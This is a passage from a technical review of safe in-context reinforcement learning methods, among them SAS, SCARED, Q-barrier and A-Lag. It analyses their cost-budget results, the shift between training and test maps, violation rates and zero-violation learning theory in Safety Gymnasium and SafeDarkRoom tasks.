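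Han and colleagues also state a bound on the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves the familiar region, but their proof doesn't establish it. One term in the bound is the probability that every step of every imagined trajectory has too high an energy, but a trajectory leaves the region if even one of its steps does. If each step independently had a 1% chance of having too high an energy, a trajectory of 1,000 steps would almost certainly leave the region. The bound also concerns only familiarity under the learned model, not actual cost.

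### What the prompts achieve

Han and colleagues tested SAS on 12 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which a Point or Car robot reaches goals, pushes a box or presses buttons. They divide cost by the cost limit, so 1 means that the agent exactly used up its allowance. As controls, they used a random imagined segment as the prompt, and a segment from the trajectory with the highest peak energy. Han and colleagues give the averages on their conference poster:

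| Version | Return | Cost relative to limit | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT without a prompt | 0.374 | 1.242 | 89.3% |
| DT with a random prompt | 0.392 | 1.125 | 90.0% |
| DT with the highest-peak prompt | 0.375 | 1.165 | 88.1% |
| DT with SAS | 0.401 | 1.033 | 87.2% |

SAS lowered the average cost by 17% and slightly raised the return, but the robot still incurred some cost in 87% of episodes. A random prompt produced more than half of the reduction, and even the prompt from the least familiar trajectory helped. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any imagined segment in the context. Selecting the segment adds a smaller improvement.

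With CDT, SAS reduced the average cost from 1.18 to 0.895, below the limit, with almost no change in return (0.389 and 0.392). Cost fell in nine of the 12 tasks and rose in three. On eight tasks from another benchmark, Bullet-Safety-Gym, cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, but return halved from 0.68 to 0.34.

Imagining 100 trajectories per stage instead of five did not clearly improve results, and it increased cost in one of the three tasks tested. If the energy estimate predicts danger poorly, a larger search only finds trajectories that score better on that poor estimate. The second stage lowered cost in all three tasks, despite the problem with its printed definition.

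### Imagined and observed evidence

Imagined collisions do no damage, so an agent can compare many possible trajectories before its first real step. However, imagined trajectories contain no new information about the task. Suppose SAS ran in SafeDarkRoom, with an obstacle hidden two cells to the right of the center. The network would imagine the map from its training data, and its imagined trajectory might pass through that cell. After a real collision in episode 1, SAS would generate its prompt for episode 2 from the same starting state, without using the collision. The Safety Gymnasium robots have an easier task because their lidar shows nearby hazards from the start.

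Observed costs come from the new map itself, but the agent has to incur them first. A-Lag also reduces a whole episode to one number. A cost of 11 raises the multiplier by the same amount whether the agent hit eleven different obstacles or the same one eleven times, so the agent can learn where the obstacles were only from the network's record.

Observed costs can also reveal errors that imagined trajectories miss. In SAS, the same network proposes the actions and predicts their consequences. If it has learned from center-heavy maps that cells near the edge are free, it will imagine safe trajectories there and follow them. A-Lag would detect the resulting collisions and raise its multiplier. But if its cost head has learned the same mistake and predicts the same low cost for every move near the edge, the higher multiplier won't change the agent's actions there.

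## What happens when the cost limit or the task is new

A network that wrongly treats cells near the edge as safe causes harm only when a task sends it there, so test results depend on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The experiments with SCARED, the Q-barrier and A-Lag use budgets that may not have come up in training, give the running robots hidden speed limits that no training task had, and place goals and hazards where they seldom appear in training maps.

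### Budgets and speed limits inside the training range

The table gives the range of budgets per episode in training and in the test.

| Experiments | SafeDarkRoom, training / test | Navigation, training / test | Running robots, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 1–15 / 1–10 | 10–50 / 10–50 | not stated / 0–5 |
| Q-barrier | 1–15 / 1–15 | 10–50 / 10–50 | not stated / 0–5 |
| A-Lag | 1–15 / 1–15 | 10–50 / 10–50 | 0–15 / 0–15 |

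Whenever the papers state a training range, the test budgets fall inside it. The agent may not have seen the exact number in training, for example 6.4 when training included 6.2 and 6.7, but no experiment is designed to test budgets outside the range. A direct test would train the agent in the grid with budgets from 5 to 15 and then test it with budgets from 1 to 4.

If a user limits the Point robot's cost to 3, the robot starts with a smaller budget than in any of the navigation experiments. Those budgets all start at 10 or more, so the network has encountered a remaining budget of 3 only in the middle of episodes.

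Kwon and colleagues came closest to testing out-of-range budgets when they trained Safe AD and A-Lag only on histories that started with the highest budget. In SafeDarkRoom, Safe AD then went over budget in 31% of episodes, compared with 23% when trained with varied budgets, and A-Lag did so in 28%, compared with 18%. With the Car robot, Safe AD trained this way exceeded its budget slightly less often (by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the three training runs), but it reached the goal only about half as often. An unfamiliar starting budget can therefore make a network exceed its budget more often or reach the goal less often.

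The hidden speed limits in the test are also close to those used in training. In the SCARED experiments, each limit is a default value times one of eleven factors from 0.5 to 1.0, and the test uses factors left out of training. A robot might train at 0.70 and 0.80 and be tested at 0.75. A-Lag uses 64 training factors between 0.5 and 2.0. If these are evenly spaced, a test limit is never more than about 1% of the default value away from a training limit. The robot still has to infer the limit from its own costs, but a policy that interpolates between training tasks can do well. Moeini and colleagues call these tasks "unseen in-distribution" and consider them easier than the shifted maps.

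### From the center to the edge

Earlier tests of in-context agents usually held out some goal positions and scattered the rest over the same map. Moeini and colleagues object that an agent can solve such tests by interpolation. If the training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard, a test goal on a white square has familiar goals all around it. They therefore changed the distribution of positions. With $d(x,c)$ for the distance between a cell $x$ and the center $c$, the probabilities of placing an obstacle or goal there are

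$$P_{\text{train}}(x) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(x,c)}}{Z_{-}}, \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha d(x,c)}}{Z_{+}},$$

where $Z_-$ and $Z_+$ make the probabilities add up to 1. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5 in their experiments. At this strength, a cell directly beside the center is about ten times as likely as a corner to hold the goal in training, and a tenth as likely in the test.

The paper also proves that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In that limit, every training position falls on the center cell and every test position falls on one of the four corners. Such a training task would be useless because the agent would start on the goal, so the proof has little bearing on the maps in the experiments.

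The overlap between the training and test distributions is the sum over all cells of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. At a strength of 0.5 on the 9 by 9 grid, $Z_-$ is 18.1 and $Z_+$ is 538.6, so the two probabilities are equal at a distance of $\ln(538.6/18.1) = 3.39$. The 37 cells within this distance contain 72% of training positions and 23% of test positions. The overlap is the 23% of test positions inside plus the 28% of training positions outside, or 51%.

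This calculation uses the ordinary distance, as the main text of the SCARED paper does, but the proof uses the squared distance. With squared distances, the overlap at the same strength would be below 0.1%, but about 94% of test goals would lie in the four corners, and an agent could simply check those. Both follow-up papers describe the ordinary distance, so 51% is probably the right figure.

Whole maps overlap much less than single positions. For independently placed objects, the overlap of two maps with $n$ objects is at most

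$$\Bigl(\sum_x \sqrt{P_{\text{train}}(x)\,P_{\text{test}}(x)}\Bigr)^{n} = \Bigl(\frac{81}{\sqrt{18.1 \times 538.6}}\Bigr)^{n} \approx 0.82^{\,n}.$$

With 25 obstacles and one goal, this is 0.6%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher because obstacles can't share a cell. So a test map as a whole almost never looks like a typical training map, although its goal position may be familiar. About 18% of training goals lie on the outermost ring of cells, compared with 62% of test goals. SCARED trains for about 1 million steps in SafeDarkRoom, with at most 1,500 steps per map, so it trains on at least 667 maps. The goal is on the outer ring in roughly 120 of them.

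The shift also changes where the danger is. If one places 25 obstacles one after another with these probabilities and keeps the starting cell free, the share of cells with an obstacle is roughly as follows:

| Part of the grid | Training maps | Test maps |
|---|---|---|
| The eight cells around the start | 65% | 10% |
| The outermost ring (32 cells) | 18% | 45% |

An agent that expects a typical training map is too cautious at the start and too confident near the edge, where most of the test goals are. But an agent that stays close to the center has a lower cost on the test maps than on the training maps, even if it has learned nothing about the new task.

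In the A-Lag experiments, Kwon and colleagues used a stricter rule for goals in the larger grid, where none of the 32 test goals is in the same position as a training goal. They also used a strength of only 0.2 in navigation, so the ratio between test and training probabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 per unit of distance, compared with 2.7 at a strength of 0.5.

In the grid and navigation tasks, the main comparisons in all three papers use only test maps with goals and hazards mostly near the edges. They show which method does better on those maps, but not how much the shift from the training maps reduces performance. To measure that, one would also run the same networks on new maps with goals and hazards near the center.

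### Raising and lowering the budget

Moeini and colleagues tested whether SCARED responds to its budget by running it with 100 different budgets in each environment. Total return rose with the budget in all five environments. The highest episode cost in a deployment followed the budget closely, and they report that nearly all episodes stayed within it. This is good evidence that the budget input controls behavior, because the network's weights are the same at every budget.

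The curve for the highest cost is an average over tasks, though, so it can hide violations. Suppose the budget is 5 and the highest episode cost is 2 in half of the deployments and 7 in the other half. The average is 4.5, which is below the budget, but half of the deployments contain a violation.

The baselines did not respond usefully to the budget. In SafeDarkRoom, the original Safe AD had a lower return at high budgets than at low ones, though its return target also rose with the budget. The results of SafeMeta and MAML with a cost penalty did not vary with the budget, which is unsurprising for MAML because its penalty is fixed.

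Kwon and colleagues later compared the Q-barrier with SCARED over the same kind of sweep. The table shows how the Q-barrier's results differ from SCARED's, averaged over all budgets.

| Environment | Total return | Average episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point navigation | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car navigation | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |

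In SafeDarkRoom, with a low budget near 1, the Q-barrier agent collected a total return above 40 out of a possible 50, while SCARED stayed below 10. The Q-barrier agent's average cost stayed within the budget, but even hitting each of the 25 obstacles once would add only 0.5 to an average over 50 episodes.

The Q-barrier's average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. This applies to the running robots, since the budget ranges for the grid and navigation start at 1 and 10. Kwon and colleagues point out that when almost no cost is allowed, small errors in the critic or the dynamics model are enough to cause a violation. The task may also contribute, because a robot can find its speed limit only by exceeding it. SafeMeta was far worse at staying within the budget in HalfCheetah, with an average cost of around 6 at a budget of 1, though it earned more return than the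 Q-barrier.

### How often and by how much

Average cost can look good even if the agent often breaks its limit. Suppose two deployments have budgets of 2 and 14, and every episode costs 6. The average cost of 6 is below the average budget of 8, yet half of the episodes cost three times what the user allowed.

In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues therefore report two more quantities. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost $G_c$ exceeds the budget $\delta$. The excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting episodes within the budget as zero. They are linked by the identity

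$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,G_c-\delta)] = \Pr(G_c>\delta)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}[\,G_c-\delta \mid G_c>\delta\,].$$

The last factor is the average overshoot among episodes that exceed the cost limit. In the example, the violation rate is 0.5 and the average overshoot is 4, so the excess cost is 2.

The next table breaks excess cost into violation rate times average overshoot. It includes the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trained on the same recordings. The overshoots are calculated from the other two numbers.

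| Environment | Safe AD | A-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 22.9% × 2.62 = 0.60 | 18.0% × 2.17 = 0.39 | 10.8% × 3.98 = 0.43 |
| Point navigation | 13.9% × 30.2 = 4.20 | 13.7% × 28.3 = 3.88 | 19.5% × 43.6 = 8.5 |
| Car navigation | 20.7% × 28.2 = 5.84 | 16.4% × 24.3 = 3.99 | 27.0% × 35.2 = 9.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% × 20.0 = 2.46 | 15.8% × 12.6 = 1.99 | 23.9% × 84.5 = 20.2 |
| Ant | 35.6% × 6.1 = 2.17 | 18.4% × 12.1 = 2.23 | 36.4% × 111.3 = 40.5 |

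In Ant, A-Lag goes over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much when it does, so the two have nearly the same excess cost. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag goes over budget more often than Safe AD but by less, and its excess cost is lower. A user whose robot breaks at the first violation would therefore choose a different method from one who pays for each unit of excess.

The violation rate alone can be misleading, as the CDT results show. In Ant, the CDT exceeds the cost limit about as often as Safe AD, but its average overshoot is 111 instead of 6. In SafeDarkRoom, it has the lowest violation rate of the three, but only because it almost never finds the goal.

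As with mean cost, most of the difference in violation rate between A-Lag and Safe AD in Ant remains with the multiplier held at 0, which gives a rate of 21.0%. Using the multiplier lowers the rate only to 18.4% and raises the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. The multiplier helps more clearly with the Car robot, lowering the violation rate from 20.1% to 16.4% and the excess cost from 5.72 to 3.99. It lowers the violation rate at least slightly in all five environments.

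In navigation, where budgets average 30, an episode that violates its budget exceeds it by 24 to 30 with Safe AD or A-Lag, perhaps because a robot stuck in a hazard keeps incurring cost. For Safe AD, the share of all cost that lies above the user's budget (excess cost divided by mean cost) is 42% with the Point robot. In HalfCheetah it is 66%, even though Safe AD's mean cost there is only 3.7.

These results pool all budgets, so they don't show whether an agent adjusts to the budget it is given. If budgets were spread evenly from 1 to 15, an agent that ignored its budget and hit exactly four obstacles in every SafeDarkRoom episode would exceed the budget in 3/14, or 21%, of episodes. Safe AD's results are similar, with a mean cost of 3.85 and a violation rate of 22.9%. Violation rates for each budget separately would show whether it adjusts.

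New conditions don't seem to be the only cause of violations. In SafeDarkRoom, the teacher that produced the training histories exceeded its budget in about 5% of episodes on the training maps, compared with 22.9% for Safe AD on the shifted maps. The gap is about as wide in Ant, with roughly 10% for the teacher and 35.6% for Safe AD, even though the test speed limits there come from the training range. Imperfect imitation may therefore account for much of the gap in both environments.

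### The cost of finding hidden hazards

An agent in SafeDarkRoom can't know on its first attempt which cells are dangerous, no matter how well it was trained. Suppose that 25 obstacles lie uniformly among the 80 cells other than the start. Walking from the center straight to the edge means entering four unseen cells. The expected cost is 4 × 25/80 = 1.25, and the probability of a walk without a collision is

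$$\frac{55}{80}\cdot\frac{54}{79}\cdot\frac{53}{78}\cdot\frac{52}{77} \approx 0.22 .$$

No choice of direction improves these odds, because all unseen cells look the same. In the larger grid of the A-Lag experiments, which has 50 obstacles among 168 cells, the walk to the edge takes six steps. Its expected cost is 1.8, and it avoids collisions only 12% of the time.

Knowing where obstacles tend to be changes the risk but doesn't remove it. On the smaller grid, a straight walk to the edge incurs an average cost of about 1.8 with the center-heavy placement of the training maps, and no cost 8% of the time. With the edge-heavy placement of the test maps, the average falls to about 0.8, and 38% of walks incur no cost. The first walk has a lower cost on the test maps, but the agent will usually need to search more cells near the edge to find the goal, and that is where the obstacles are concentrated.

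An agent that explores can't avoid collisions, but it can stay within its budget. With a budget of 1, an agent that keeps walking after its first collision exceeds the budget on 37% of straight walks to the edge of the smaller grid, assuming uniform obstacles. An agent never exceeds a budget of 1 or more if it steps back to the free cell it came from after every collision and, once its budget is used up, stays on known free cells until the episode ends. If it also remembers every obstacle, it has at most 25 collisions in the whole deployment. This strategy makes the search slow when the budget is low.

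The hidden obstacles therefore explain why early episodes have a cost, but not why violation rates in the grid are 18% to 23%. Those rates come from networks that keep exploring when they should stop, or don't retain information about what they have hit. A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fall after the first episode in all five environments, as expected if a lack of early information is part of the problem. In Ant, Safe AD's violation rate drops in the second episode but then rises again, although by then the robot has more information about its speed limit.

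### Learning with zero violations

Theorists who study CMDPs have asked whether an agent can learn an unknown task without ever violating the constraint. They usually count a violation only when the policy's *expected* cost for an episode exceeds the limit.

Before the first episode, the agent has no data about the task. Its first policy is guaranteed to be safe only if someone knows this in advance. That policy also needs some slack, meaning an expected cost $c_0$ strictly below the budget $\delta$, or there is no room to try anything else. Suppose the agent follows the safe policy with probability $1-p$ and an untested policy with probability $p$. If the worst possible cost of an episode is $C_{\max}$, the mixture is certain to meet the constraint when

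$$(1-p)\,c_0 + p\,C_{\max} \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \le \frac{\delta-c_0}{C_{\max}-c_0}.$$

In SafeDarkRoom, staying at the center costs nothing, and an episode of 30 steps can cost at most 30. With a budget of 5, the agent may use the untested policy in one episode out of six, or about eight times in a deployment of 50 episodes. With a budget of 1, it may do so in one episode out of 30, or fewer than two times per deployment, and with a budget of 0 it may not do so at all. As the agent learns which cells are free, the worst possible cost of a new policy falls, so the agent can explore more often. The step-back rule above is much faster because it uses the fact that obstacles don't move and a collision costs exactly 1.

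In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent that knows a strictly safe policy can avoid all violations with high probability, while its total shortfall in return over $K$ episodes grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$. The average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, it can still keep the total violation below a bound that doesn't grow with $K$. The results apply to a single task with a finite number of states, and the bounds are probably too loose to be much use for a deployment of 10 to 50 episodes.

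A strictly safe policy is easy to find in these test environments, as long as the budget is above zero. An agent can stay where it starts in the grid and navigation tasks, and a running robot can stay below the lowest speed limit in the range. Ni and Kamgarpour's method for unknown tasks relies on such a policy. SCARED, Safe AD, the Q-barrier and A-Lag have no rule that switches to a safe policy when the budget runs out, so the network must have learned to stop on its own.

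The teacher that Kwon and colleagues wrote for the navigation tasks does have such a rule. When the budget is gone, the robot leaves any ground where it has incurred a cost and then stands still. Even with the stronger of its two motor policies, the teacher exceeded the budget in 11.5% of episodes with the Point robot and 12.7% with the Car robot. A moving robot can't stop instantly, and driving out of a hazard may add cost, so a rule like this has to take effect before the budget runs out.
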